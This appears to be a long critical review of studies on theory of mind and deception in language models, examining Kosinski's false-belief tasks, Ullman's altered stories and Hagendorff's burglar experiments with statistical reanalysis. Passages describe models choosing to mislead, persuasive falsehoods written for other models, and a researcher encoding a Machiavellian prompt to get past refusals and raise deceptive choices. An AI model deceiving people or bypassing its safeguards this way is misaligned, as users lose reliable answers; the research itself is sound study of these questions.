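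Kosinski published probabilities of this kind in the early versions, but only for text-davinci-003 and only for two example stories. He gave the model the popcorn story one sentence at a time and recorded what it expected Sam to love eating. After the sentences about the label and about Sam never having seen the bag before, "popcorn" and "chocolate" were about equally likely. Adding that she couldn't see inside raised "chocolate" to about 80 per cent and lowered "popcorn" to about 15. After she opened the bag, "popcorn" rose to about 100.

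In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box. The model gave an 80 per cent probability that John would look in the basket after he put the cat there, and 10 per cent after Mark moved it while John was watching. When Mark moved it in John's absence, the model still predicted that John would look in the basket. These curves show that the model's predictions depended on what the characters had seen, at least in those stories. The same measurements for all eleven models would have shown how this dependence grew from one model to the next.

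Kosinski also shuffled the words of the two stories 10,000 times each. Text-davinci-003 then got all three answers right for 3 per cent of the shuffled popcorn stories and 11 per cent of the shuffled cat stories. Picking at random between two words would get all three right 12.5 per cent of the time. So the model wasn't just counting words. The check doesn't rule out more complex patterns, such as a label mentioned near the end of a story, and a critic looked for patterns of this kind.

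### Ullman's altered stories

Within weeks of the first version of Kosinski's paper, the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman tested text-davinci-003 on altered versions of its two example stories (*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, 2023). He changed each story so that the character no longer had a mistaken belief or the question was about a different character. The table gives the probability of the answer he counts as wrong, first after a sentence that mentions the belief and then after one that implies it.

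| Change to the story | Direct sentence | Indirect sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | 97% | 74% |
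| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

With the direct sentence, the model got all eight wrong, each time giving the wrong word a probability of at least 87 per cent. A model that made scattered slips would not do this, so the result is much better evidence of a systematic failure than the falling pass rates in Kosinski's study. In the four stories about the bag, text-davinci-003 behaved very much like the imaginary model that repeats the label, and Ullman observed that the effect was strong when Sam read the label at the end of the story.

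The results with the indirect sentences are more mixed. The difference described above can be computed for three of the changes to the bag story, leaving out the case where Sam cannot read, since she then has no particular reason to believe anything about the contents. When the bag became transparent, the probability of "chocolate" fell by 4 points with the direct sentence and 46 with the indirect one. It fell by 2 and 1 points when a friend had told Sam the truth, and by 12 and 19 when she had written the label herself. The model was therefore slightly sensitive to what Sam knew in most cases and clearly sensitive in one, which is the only case a right-or-wrong score would detect.

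A correction in Ullman's paper shows that a single extra space can reverse a right-or-wrong score. He first reported that the model also failed the indirect question about the transparent bag, but later found that his text had two spaces instead of one before "Sam finds the bag". With the extra space, the model gave the wrong answer, "chocolate", a probability of 53 per cent. Removing the space lowered "chocolate" to 36 per cent and put the correct answer, "popcorn", ahead at 58 per cent, so the model passed.

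Ullman's stories can't show how often the model would fail on altered stories in general, because there are only eight, he chose them for the failures they caused, and he says he doesn't list every case he tried. Most of the altered cat stories also keep the sentence saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which might lead a reader to expect him to be mistaken even though he could see the cat. This probably doesn't fully explain the errors, since Ullman got the same ones when he added that John looks carefully around the room.

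Ullman also argues that failures should outweigh the average in tests of this kind. Suppose a machine gets a hundred simple multiplications such as 5 × 5 right and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99 per cent, but the one failure suggests that it memorized the simple answers and never learned to multiply. Kosinski's final rule follows the same principle within each task, because a task with even one wrong answer out of sixteen earns no point. However, he still averages the scores across tasks. On Ullman's view, the ten tasks that GPT-4 failed might matter more than the thirty it solved, if it failed them all for the same reason.

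The final version of Kosinski's study, which cites Ullman, answers part of the objection. Its controls include stories in which the character learns the truth, much as in Ullman's variations, and GPT-4 got every question right in 75 per cent of the tasks. A model that always repeated the label, or always expected a mistake, could not have done that. The result for text-davinci-003 supports Ullman, because its earlier score, which had suggested the ability of a nine-year-old, did not hold up once the controls were added. Ullman had expected something like this. He compared testing models to the punishment in Greek myth of filling a leaky basin, because by the time somebody shows that one system lacks an ability, someone claims it for a newer one.

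Kosinski and Ullman also disagree about what passing would mean. In the early versions of his paper, Kosinski argues that either the models can attribute beliefs to others, or they solve the tasks through unknown regularities in language, in which case psychologists would have to re-examine decades of research on children who took the same tests. Ullman thinks we can avoid both conclusions, because when we judge whether someone understands other minds, we can consider what kind of process probably produced their answers as well as the answers themselves. A test may then be valid for children, whose minds we know a good deal about, and still be weak evidence about a machine trained on text that includes the test.

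In the final version of his paper, Kosinski approaches the question through the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese follows written instructions so well that people outside the room think they are talking to a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either. Kosinski accepts this for a single artificial neuron but not for a network. He imagines replacing every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny room whose operator copies what that neuron did. He argues that the copy should be credited with understanding Chinese, though no operator understands it, and that if one builds the copy up from a single neuron, theory of mind must emerge at some point. He leaves it to the reader to decide whether language models have reached that point.

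Here "emerge" has yet another meaning, that a whole network has a property its individual parts lack. This could be true of a small model as well as a large one, and neither the sixteen-answer rule nor a graded score would affect it. The argument also doesn't address Ullman's point, because a network may solve false-belief stories by tracking beliefs or by a simpler method, and the thought experiment doesn't show which one a given language model uses.

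### Gradual progress or a sudden jump

The final version of Kosinski's paper describes the results as "gradual progress", but he has sounded different in interviews. Stanford's business school reports that when he returned to the tasks with the latest models in January, "Suddenly, the model started getting all of those tasks right". After publication, he told PsyPost (2025) that the "sheer speed of progress" had surprised him most. These descriptions are compatible, because steady improvement will surprise someone who tests models at long intervals with a score that stays at zero until most answers are right.

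Some readers have taken the results as evidence of a threshold. *Making sense of transformer success* concludes from the August 2023 figures that models with fewer than 100 billion parameters have no theory of mind, GPT-3.5 with 175 billion matches a three-year-old, and GPT-4 with over a trillion matches a seven-year-old. But Kosinski lists the size of GPT-4 as unknown. His largest model below 100 billion had only 6.7 billion parameters, and a model can score zero under his rule and still have some of the ability. So the figures fit a gradual rise as well as they fit a threshold at 100 billion.

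Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to the journal that published Kosinski's study, argue that "the sudden jump in performance in newer models" makes it likely that developers explicitly trained or engineered them to solve such tasks. If so, the ability was not an unintended by-product. But because all sixteen answers must be right, a rise from 20 to 75 per cent of tasks may correspond to a rise from 90 to 98 per cent of single answers, which ordinary improvement could explain. Explicit training remains possible, but the scores are weak evidence for or against it.

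The letter proposes a better test of the idea. A model trained on false-belief stories should always predict a false belief, so it would answer wrongly when told that the container is transparent. Ullman had tried this two years earlier, and text-davinci-003 did get the direct question wrong. That result doesn't show whether anyone trained the model on such stories deliberately, because the classic ones are common in ordinary text, and Ullman suggests that repeated exposure to them could produce the same habit. GPT-4 can't have solved its 30 tasks by predicting a false belief every time, since each task also included stories in which the character was right.

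Pang and colleagues make two further suggestions. Researchers could write tasks whose structure differs radically from anything in the published literature, instead of giving old structures new characters and objects. They could also train older models on more text and see whether scores rise sharply, which would indicate that patterns in the training data are enough to explain success. The first test would be informative whatever the outcome, but the second is harder to interpret because a model might learn to follow beliefs from the added text just as easily as a shortcut.

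Pang and colleagues take their broader advice from animal research. Morgan's Canon, a principle from early comparative psychology, recommends explaining behaviour by a simpler mental process when one is enough. They admit that the principle may lack justification, and they warn against the opposite error of ignoring simple association. They don't deny that language models could have a theory of mind, but they consider success on isolated tasks insufficient and ask for several kinds of evidence, as researchers gathered for animals and young children. Kosinski does not seem to have published a reply.

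## Deception: what a choice between two options can show

Kosinski's rule could hide progress because a model needed sixteen right answers to earn a point. In his study of deception, Hagendorff counted each answer separately, so his scores were not pushed towards zero in this way. They still differ sharply between models, from about 50 per cent for the weakest to nearly 100 per cent for GPT-4. But each question had only two options and the questions were very similar, which together can turn a modest change in a model's preferences into a large change in its score.

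### An unsuspecting burglar and a warned one

Hagendorff tested ten models in July 2023, including several GPT models and two openly available ones, BLOOM and FLAN-T5. He gave them two basic tasks. In the room task, a burglar asks the model which room holds the expensive item. In the label task, the model is alone with two closed boxes and a label that names the expensive item, and it must stick the label on one of the boxes before the burglar comes in.

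Each task has a simple version, in which the burglar suspects nothing and the model can protect the item by indicating the wrong place. In the harder version, which Hagendorff calls second-order deception, a friend has told the model that the burglar knows the model plans to trick him. The burglar will then presumably avoid the place the model indicates, so the model has to indicate the item's real location. Hagendorff counts this true answer as the deceptive one, because it leads the burglar to a false belief.

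This makes four tasks, each with 120 variants of one story. Each variant appears with its two options in both orders, which gives 240 questions per task. Hagendorff also wrote a false-belief counterpart to each task, in which the model has already indicated the wrong place to a visitor and only has to predict where the visitor will look.

| Task | GPT-4, deceptive choices | ChatGPT, deceptive choices | GPT-4, correct predictions | ChatGPT, correct predictions |
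|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room, unsuspecting | 98.3% | 89.6% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Label, unsuspecting | 100% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 83.3% |
| Room, warned | 11.7% | 5.8% | 95.4% | 85.8% |
| Label, warned | 62.1% | 3.3% | 98.8% | 93.8% |

Among the older models, text-davinci-003 chose the deceptive option 62.7 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, 49.6 per cent. Hagendorff gives these averages "across tasks" in his discussion of the simple versions, so they probably cover those two tasks, though he doesn't say so.

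ChatGPT often refused the room task, saying it would not assist in illegal activities, so Hagendorff told it to start its response with "I would". Its scores on that task show what it chose when the prompt discouraged refusal, but give little evidence of how it would have behaved without that instruction.

### How similar questions produce a step

At a temperature of 0, a model picks the option to which it assigns the higher probability. Let its preference on a question be the natural logarithm of the ratio of the deceptive option's probability to the other option's. The model gives the deceptive answer whenever this preference is positive and the other answer whenever it is negative, regardless of the preference's size.

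The preference will vary a little from story to story. Suppose it follows a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, which measures the spread across stories. The share of deceptive answers is then:

score = Φ(*m*/*s*)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The table shows how the score changes as the mean preference rises from −1 to +1.

| Mean preference *m* | Probability of the deceptive option in an average story | Score if *s* = 0.5 | Score if *s* = 2 |
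|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 2% | 31% |
| −0.5 | 38% | 16% | 40% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 84% | 60% |
| 1 | 73% | 98% | 69% |

The model changes by the same amount in both columns, but its score rises from 31 to 69 per cent when the stories differ a great deal and from 2 to 98 per cent when they are nearly alike.

Hagendorff's stories were probably closer to the second case. He had GPT-4 write the variants and allowed it to add details, but told it twice not to change the structure of the task. One variant has Frank, a worn-out paperback and a Ming vase in a mansion, and another has a different burglar, object and building. Nobody has published the spread of the models' preferences, so the size of the effect is unknown.

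The formula can also be used to calculate the mean preference, relative to the spread, from a score. A score of 62.7 per cent implies a mean preference about 0.3 times the spread, and GPT-4's 98.3 per cent on the room task implies one about 2.1 times the spread. The recorded choices are consistent with a spread of 0.5 for both models, in which case the probability of the deceptive option in an average story rose from 54 to 74 per cent between them. They are also consistent with a spread of 2, in which case it rose from 66 to 99 per cent.

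A habit of favouring the option that comes first can create a step too. Suppose this habit adds 1 to the model's preference for the deceptive option when that option comes first and subtracts 1 when it comes second. A model with no leaning towards deception will then answer deceptively in one order but not the other, and score 50 per cent. It will still score 50 per cent when its leaning reaches 0.9, although without the habit that leaning would give a 71 per cent probability of a deceptive answer. Once the leaning passes 1, the model answers deceptively in both orders and the score jumps to 100 per cent.

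Hagendorff reversed the options, which stops models from succeeding by such habits. But it also means that a model can make a good deal of progress and still score 50 per cent. He suspected that some older models used simple response heuristics on the false-belief tasks. He published all the responses, so other researchers could check whether the weak models' deceptive answers follow the order of the options. Averaging each model's preference over the two orders would cancel the effect of the habit. Researchers could estimate those preferences by running each question many times at a temperature of 1, as Kosinski did for a few stories.

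Hagendorff writes that "it is again difficult to define a threshold" above which models can deceive, so the step matters more for his statement that the older models lacked the ability.

### What 240 versions of one story can establish

Hagendorff reports a p-value below 0.001 for every score of GPT-4 and ChatGPT on the four deception tasks. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if some default assumption is true, here that the model picks between the options at random. For GPT-4's 236 deceptive answers out of 240, his test compares 236 and 4 with the 120 and 120 expected from guessing:

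χ² = (236 − 120)²/120 + (4 − 120)²/120 = 224.27

Any value above 10.83 gives a p-value below 0.001. The calculation treats the answers as 240 independent coin tosses, but they come from 120 versions of one story, each asked twice. A model that misleads Frank about the vase will very likely mislead another burglar about a stamp collection.

Statisticians have a standard correction for answers that resemble one another. If *r* is the correlation between any two of *n* answers, they carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

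n / (1 + (n − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of 0.1, the 240 answers are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.5, to two. Which correlation matters depends on the claim. If the claim is only about how GPT-4 answers this particular story with new names and objects, the variants can serve as a sample of such stories, and 236 out of 240 is convincing. But a claim that GPT-4 can deceive needs a sample of different situations, and the simple tasks contain only two.

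A model that understood nothing about deception, but always chose the same option in a given situation, would have a one in four chance of looking like a perfect deceiver on both simple tasks if either option were equally likely to be its fixed choice. Each score would still have a p-value far below 0.001.

The test also gives tiny p-values when a model fails. GPT-4 scored 11.7 per cent on the room task with a warned burglar, which gives a χ² of 141 because 28 out of 240 is far from the 120 expected by chance. A small p-value therefore shows only that the answers were not random guesses. Hagendorff acknowledges part of this problem in his limitations, writing that he varied a set of abstract scenarios instead of testing a wide range of realistic ones.

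### Did the older models lack the ability?

In his abstract, Hagendorff writes that deception strategies were "nonexistent in earlier LLMs", and he says that text-davinci-003 and GPT-2 XL performed at chance level, which proves "their inability to understand deception". By his own standard, text-davinci-003 did not perform at chance level. If its average covers the two simple tasks, it gave 301 deceptive answers out of 480, and the test he applied to GPT-4 gives a χ² of 31 and a p-value far below 0.001. That test may be too lenient because the stories are similar, but the same would be true for GPT-4. The result suggests that text-davinci-003 had a weak or inconsistent preference for the deceptive option. Keller and Eisenmann nevertheless cite the study for the claim that the model fails to deceive even in simple scenarios.

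A model can average about 50 per cent without guessing. ChatGPT's four deception scores average 49.2 per cent, almost the same as GPT-2 XL's, though ChatGPT answered nearly every simple question deceptively and nearly every hard one non-deceptively. The older models' averages could also combine very high and very low scores, and only their scores on each task can rule that out.

A different test found misleading behaviour in much smaller models. In *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*, Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024) used GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They asked each model to write explanations defending wrong answers to exam questions or attacking right ones, and collected more than 10,000. A second model then judged whether each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 judged nearly 70 per cent of answers correctly without an explanation,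 but only about 20 per cent after reading a misleading one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Explanations from the smallest Llama model also misled GPT-3.5.

GPT-3.5, the most capable of the four models, was the least deceptive writer. The researchers read 480 explanations without knowing which model had written them, and found that GPT-3.5 had declined to defend the false claim in 15.8 per cent of cases, against about 5 per cent for each Llama model. Excluding these refusals weakened the correlation between a writer's ability and its success at misleading from −0.87 to −0.46. A researcher who looked only at how often models misled others might conclude that the ability to deceive shrinks as models improve.

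This experiment tests something easier than Hagendorff did, so it doesn't refute him. When the answer was wrong, the instructions told the writer that someone had already proved it correct and asked for an explanation. The writer therefore didn't need to plan a false belief, and could mislead the reader without knowing that the answer was wrong. The judges were also easy to fool. Simply asserting that an answer was correct or incorrect worked extremely well on the smallest Llama model, though much less well on GPT-3.5. The experiment shows that small models can write persuasive falsehoods on request. Hagendorff asked whether they can work out when a falsehood would serve a goal, and his scores for weak models don't settle that.

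### Scores far below guessing

Hagendorff accurately describes the models' performance with a warned burglar as weak, but leaves out how regular the errors were. On 240 questions, a model that guessed would score between 44 and 56 per cent about nineteen times in twenty. ChatGPT scored 5.8 and 3.3 per cent, so it must have been following some rule that gave the wrong answer almost every time.

ChatGPT most likely followed the rule of indicating the place where the item isn't. That rule scores 100 per cent when the burglar is unsuspecting and zero when the burglar has been warned, which is very close to ChatGPT's pattern. Hagendorff similarly writes that ChatGPT seems to "mistake" the hard tasks for their easier counterparts. He also says that models often lose track of which item is in which place. That would explain scattered errors and scores nearer 50 per cent, but not a score of 3 per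 cent.

ChatGPT could use the information it ignored here when it was asked a different question. In the matching false-belief tasks, somebody has warned the visitor about the trick, and ChatGPT correctly predicted where the visitor would look in 86 and 94 per cent of cases. GPT-4 did so in 95 and 99 per cent. GPT-4 could also follow beliefs about beliefs in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, where its scores did not differ significantly from those of adults at most levels of nesting and were higher on sixth-order questions. The difficulty in the burglar stories was apparently turning a prediction about the burglar into a choice of what to tell him.

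In Hagendorff's published example of the label task, a chest holds a valuable artefact and a cardboard box holds a rubber duck. GPT-4 put the label on the box and explained that the burglar would distrust it and steal the chest, "which actually contains the artifact". It still concluded that he would end up with the duck. GPT-4 had predicted the burglar's behaviour correctly but failed to work out what that meant for its goal. An experimenter who recorded only the choice would see an ordinary wrong answer and miss the correct prediction.

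Hagendorff then added one sentence to the prompt, asking both models to think step by step about everyone's intentions, beliefs and knowledge. GPT-4's score rose from 11.7 to 70 per cent on the room task and from 62.1 to 72.9 per cent on the label task, while ChatGPT did not improve significantly and ended below 4 per cent on both. GPT-4's parameters had not changed, so its low first score on the room task was not proof that it lacked the ability.

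The evidence for the smaller gain is also weaker than Hagendorff reports. He gives a p-value below 0.001, but his calculation treats the first score as exact and allows for chance only in the second. A standard comparison that allows for chance in both gives a p-value of about 0.01, even before any correction for the similarity of the stories.

Scores on the hard tasks fell and then rose from the oldest model to the newest. Text-davinci-001 scored 48.3 per cent, ChatGPT averaged 4.6 and GPT-4 averaged 36.9, or 71.5 with step-by-step reasoning. ChatGPT's low score probably reflects a gain in ability rather than a loss, since a model has to understand the simple task before it can apply the simple solution so consistently to the hard ones.

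### A goal that the story supplies

Hagendorff wrote the goal of protecting the item into each story and gave the model only two places to indicate. The options do not include refusing, calling for help or claiming not to know. If the burglar is unsuspecting, only indicating the wrong place serves the goal.

Success on the simple tasks therefore shows that a model can follow an instruction that requires misleading someone. The model may do this by working out what the burglar will believe. Keller and Eisenmann cite Wimmer and Perner's observation that a deceiver must represent another person's wrong belief as a step in a plan, which is why deception interests theory-of-mind researchers. But a model could also pass by applying the rule that fits ChatGPT's errors, without representing anyone's beliefs.

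Altered stories would help to tell these explanations apart, as Ullman's did for false beliefs. For example, if the burglar can see into both boxes, a label can't mislead him, and a model that tracks beliefs should account for this. The instructions given to GPT-4 for writing the variants ruled out such stories by forbidding transparent containers. This kept the expected answers valid, but it also removed one of the alterations that text-davinci-003 had failed on.

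Hagendorff ran an informative control in which he removed the burglar and the goal, so that somebody merely wanted to look at the expensive item. GPT-4 then indicated the wrong room in 1 story out of 240, and ChatGPT did so in 22. In the label task, the figures were 55 and 86. He calls these choices a sign of slight misalignment, but they could equally be mistakes about which box held what. He argues elsewhere in the paper that errors don't count as deception without a systematic pattern that benefits the deceiver.

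He also preceded the neutral stories with a passage that asked the model to imagine itself among rivals and describe how it would pursue its interests, by unethical means if necessary. Psychologists call this manipulative attitude Machiavellianism. He encoded part of the passage to get past the models' refusals. Misleading choices by GPT-4 rose from 0.4 to 59.6 per cent in the room task and from 22.9 to 90.8 per cent in the label task. ChatGPT's rose to 53.3 and 49.2 per cent in the same tasks. Because each story offered two options, scores this close to 50 per cent could mean that the passage made ChatGPT deceptive in about half of the stories, or that it distracted the model so much that it guessed.

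The preprint and the published article report the same scores but describe this experiment differently. In the preprint, the passage can alter models' "propensity to deceive", while in the article it can trigger "misaligned deceptive behavior". The article also adds a warning that the experiments can't show whether models have an intention or "drive" to deceive. Marketplace's *AI is learning how to lie* (2024) reported that the results didn't trouble the article's author at that stage.

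*AI deception?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log about press coverage of the study, objects that such papers attribute theory of mind and an intention to communicate to chatbots without seriously discussing the philosophical problems. Hagendorff briefly addresses this by comparing his use of psychological words to their use for animals. But the article's abstract also says that models "understand and induce false beliefs in other agents", which goes further than reporting which room they named.

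### What GPT-4's near-perfect score still needs

The objections about steps and chance levels concern comparisons between models. They don't explain why GPT-4 gave the deceptive answer to 476 of the 480 simple questions, because a scoring rule can exaggerate the difference between two models but can't make one of them choose correctly almost every time. GPT-4 wasn't guessing, and it wasn't favouring the first option, since it succeeded with the options in either order. It also had no fixed habit of indicating the wrong room, since it rarely did so in the neutral stories, which gave it no reason to.

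The remaining explanations are that GPT-4 worked out what the burglar would believe, or that it used a simpler rule about protecting things from thieves. Even the simpler rule requires a model to track where the item is, recognize the threat and act against it in stories it hasn't seen before. GPT-4 had some advantage in reading these stories because it wrote the variants itself, although Hagendorff wrote the underlying scenarios and people checked the results. Under either explanation, a consistent choice to mislead matters to anyone who relies on a system's answers.

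Hagendorff also looked for a link between deception and the understanding of false beliefs. Across the ten models, scores on the simple versions of the two kinds of task had correlations of 0.61 for rooms and 0.67 for labels. He writes that these coefficients "must be treated with caution" because he tested so few models. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the rooms correlation runs from about zero to 0.9. That interval assumes that the models are independent, but most of them came from one company.

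These results are for models from 2023, and researchers have since studied deception in games with other players. In a July 2026 review, Keller and Eisenmann describe a murder game in which GPT-4 escaped detection more often than smaller models did, and a version of the party game Werewolf in which a system built on GPT-4 won as often as people did when playing the deceptive role. They call the Werewolf result early evidence that language models may be able to deceive people strategically.

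## Size, release date and training method: what a comparison of models must separate

The models in Hagendorff's study differed in size, age, training text and training method, so GPT-4's high deception scores may not be due to its size. Keller and Eisenmann write that the cause of the leap is still unclear, and list larger models, memorization from larger datasets and newer training methods as possible causes.

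To show that an ability emerged with scale, researchers must compare models that differ in size and in as little else as possible. Kosinski's list of models allows a partial check, because it includes several GPT-3 models of different sizes and several of the same size.

### Where Kosinski's scores rose

Four of the GPT-3 models that Kosinski tested share a version number and date in his list, and seem to differ mainly in size. The table compares them with the later models, using his size estimates.

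| Models compared | Parameters | Tasks solved out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| ada-001, babbage-001, curie-001, davinci-001 | 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion, 175 billion | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| davinci-001, davinci-002, davinci-003 | 175 billion each | 0, 2, 8 |
| davinci-003, ChatGPT-3.5 | 175 billion each | 8, 8 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 175 billion, unknown | 8, 30 |

In the series where little else changed, size grew 500-fold and the score stayed at zero. The whole rise, from zero tasks to eight, came among models that Kosinski estimates are the same size. If he is right, more parameters can't explain it, and the cause must be the training text, the training method or both. OpenAI had adapted davinci-002 to follow instructions and trained davinci-003 on human ratings. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because two equally able models would produce a gap as wide as eight to zero only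 about once in 200 comparisons. The first step, from zero to two, could easily be chance.

Size may still matter in combination with training. Wei and colleagues reported one group's finding that instruction tuning helped only models of around 100 billion parameters. Kosinski's list includes no small model with davinci-003's training, so it can't show whether that training would have helped a model with 6.7 billion parameters.

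The list also has no GPT-3 model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, the same 26-fold gap as in the arithmetic experiments, so it couldn't have shown at what size in that range an ability appeared. The sizes are an outsider's estimates, because OpenAI didn't disclose them.

GPT-4 made the largest gain in Kosinski's study. He calls it the "latest and largest" model, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed its size, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from size. BLOOM, which is as large as davinci-002 and newer, did much worse, so neither a large size nor a later release date was enough for a high score.

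Kosinski also found a correlation of 0.98 between models' scores on the container stories and their scores on the stories about moved objects. He suggests that a single ability drives both scores. But seven of the eleven models solved no tasks of either kind, so the correlation depends mostly on the other four. Any general improvement would raise both scores, whether from size, data or further training.

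### What zero out of forty can rule out

A model that solves none of 40 tasks may still be able to solve a few tasks of that kind. If its true success rate is *r*, the chance that it fails all 40 is:

(1 − *r*)^40

The probability of scoring zero falls to 5 per cent when the true rate *r* is about 7.2 per cent. A score of zero is therefore compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with any true rate up to about 7 per cent. This limit comes from the number of test items, so it would apply even if each task had only one question.

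If mistakes are independent, that rate under Kosinski's sixteen-answer rule corresponds to getting about 85 per cent of single answers right. The seven models that scored zero could therefore have had any accuracy on single answers from chance up to about 85 per cent.

The scores above zero are also uncertain. For eight successes in 40 independent tasks, a standard 95 per cent interval runs from 9 to 36 per cent. Kosinski's interval, 11 to 29 per cent, is too narrow for 40 tasks.

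More tasks would help, but a researcher needs about 300 without a success to show that a model's success rate is below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 per cent. Using the probabilities of the model's answers requires fewer tasks. A researcher can measure the probability that the model gives the right answer to each of a task's sixteen questions, then multiply these probabilities to get the chance that the model would pass the task at a temperature of 1. A model that gives every right answer a probability of 0.8 would pass about 3 per cent of the time, and a single task is enough to measure this.

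Kosinski published such probabilities for GPT-4 on two example stories. Most of the right answers had a probability above 99 per cent. But in the control where Sam looks into the bag before reading the label, GPT-4 gave the right answer, "popcorn", a probability of 88.5 per cent and "chocolate" 11.5 per cent. Scoring at a temperature of 0 counts this as a success, the same as an answer with a probability above 99 per cent.

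### Reasoning errors that appeared and then vanished

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, reported that a type of mistake "emerged" in OpenAI's GPT models. They gave the models trick questions that psychologists use to study hasty thinking. Some were modelled on the cognitive reflection test, whose best-known question asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the ball costs 5. The others were semantic illusions, which hide a false assumption in the question. A classic one asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, and people often answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah.

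As the models grew in size and linguistic proficiency, they increasingly gave the tempting wrong answer. This trend ended with ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which usually answered correctly. An error that is absent in small models and present in larger ones would fit Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence, except that the definition refers to an "ability".

Falling into the trap takes some skill. To say that the ball costs 10 cents, a model has to recognize a question about prices and subtract one number from the other. Weaker models may produce an answer that has nothing to do with the question. Suppose that three successive models give these answers:

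| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | 5% | 90% |
| Tempting but wrong | 10% | 80% | 5% |
| Wrong in some other way | 90% | 15% | 5% |

In this invented example, counting the kinds of wrong answer shows that B had learned to read the question. A right-or-wrong score would miss this, because it would go from 0 to 5 to 90 per cent, with little difference between A and B.

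Model size is a poor explanation for why the pattern ended. Kosinski's list puts both ChatGPT-3.5 and davinci-003 at 175 billion parameters, so on those estimates the errors disappeared without any change in size. Someone extrapolating the earlier trend would have expected larger models to make more of these errors. That forecast would have failed because the trend reversed, and a graded score would not necessarily have prevented this.

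ChatGPT often worked through the question in writing before answering, which Hagendorff and colleagues compare to people using a notepad. This doesn't explain all of the improvement, since the ChatGPT models stayed accurate when the researchers stopped them from writing out their reasoning. OpenAI may have trained them on more puzzles of this type, or the further training for conversation may have taught them to check the question. Comparing the finished products can't separate these explanations.

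Titles also differ on which model the errors "disappeared" in. The full title of the June 2023 preprint *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) names GPT-4, though its abstract says ChatGPT also avoided the errors. The title of the journal version names ChatGPT. An earlier preprint, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022), has neither "emerged" nor "disappeared" in its title.

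### Scoring false-belief stories by probability

A graded score on a psychological test was available early in this debate. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote 12 false-belief stories in 16 versions each, 192 in all. In one story, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket while Sean either watches or is out of the room. The model then continues a sentence such as "Sean goes to get the book from the". The researchers varied which place the story mentioned first and which it mentioned last, and mentioned both places equally often.

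They tested whether the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two places' probabilities changed with what Sean had seen. This can show that a model responds to what Sean knows even when its right-or-wrong score is no better than guessing. Suppose the logarithm of the box-to-basket ratio is 1.5 when Sean was away and 0.5 when he watched. The model favours the box both times, so it gets one story right and one wrong, the same as a model that ignores the story. But its odds for the box are about 2.7 times higher when Sean was away, so it is using what he saw.

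Trott and colleagues preregistered their main analysis and ran it on text-davinci-002. What the character in each story had seen clearly affected the model's probabilities. The model gave the correct location the higher probability in 74.5 per cent of the stories, while people answered correctly 82.7 per cent of the time. The human figure covers only participants who passed two attention checks, which excluded nearly half of the original 1,156. With everyone included, it was 55.8 per cent.

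The probabilities also showed biases unrelated to beliefs. Mentioning the book's original location first multiplied the odds the model gave it by about 3.7. The model favoured the book's real location when Sean "goes to get the book" and its original location when he "thinks the book is in" a place. A bias like this can push many answers past the halfway point at once, as a habit of choosing the first option could in Hagendorff's test.

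The same model solved only 5 per cent of Kosinski's tasks, but the two results don't conflict, because a model had to give sixteen correct answers to solve each task.

Trott and colleagues tested GPT-3 models from about 350 million to about 175 billion parameters, with a base version and an instruction-tuned version at each size. The smallest models did no better than guessing, which would get 50 per cent right. The largest base model got 60.4 per cent right, and text-davinci-002, at about the same size, got 73.4. So the 500-fold increase in size raised the base models' accuracy to about 10 points above guessing, and changes in training at the largest size added another 13.

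That comparison used the model's most likely next word instead of the graded score, and counted any word other than the two places as wrong. Base models may give other words more often than tuned models do, which would make the effect of training look larger than it was. The researchers had the probabilities for the main analysis, and repeating that analysis at every model size would have shown whether the smallest models scored zero or were only below the level where their answers changed. They treat the result as evidence that the task requires large, powerful models, but note that the separate effects of model size and amount of training text remain unclear.

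### Eleven models and 73 children

Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) designed the study in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* to compare base and instruction-tuned models. In the spring of 2023 they tested four base models and seven tuned ones, ranging from 7 billion parameters to an estimated 340 billion or more, and gave the same tests to 73 children aged seven to ten. One test used the ordinary false-belief story, and another required working out what one character thinks another believes. The others covered lies, jokes and sarcasm, and statements with beliefs nested up to five levels deep.

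Averaged over all the tests, no base model reached the children's level, not even BLOOM or the original GPT-3, which each have about 175 billion parameters. The models that approached or passed the children were all large and instruction-tuned. This fits the idea that size and further training are both needed, and it fits Kosinski's results, where the score rose among GPT-3 models of the same size.

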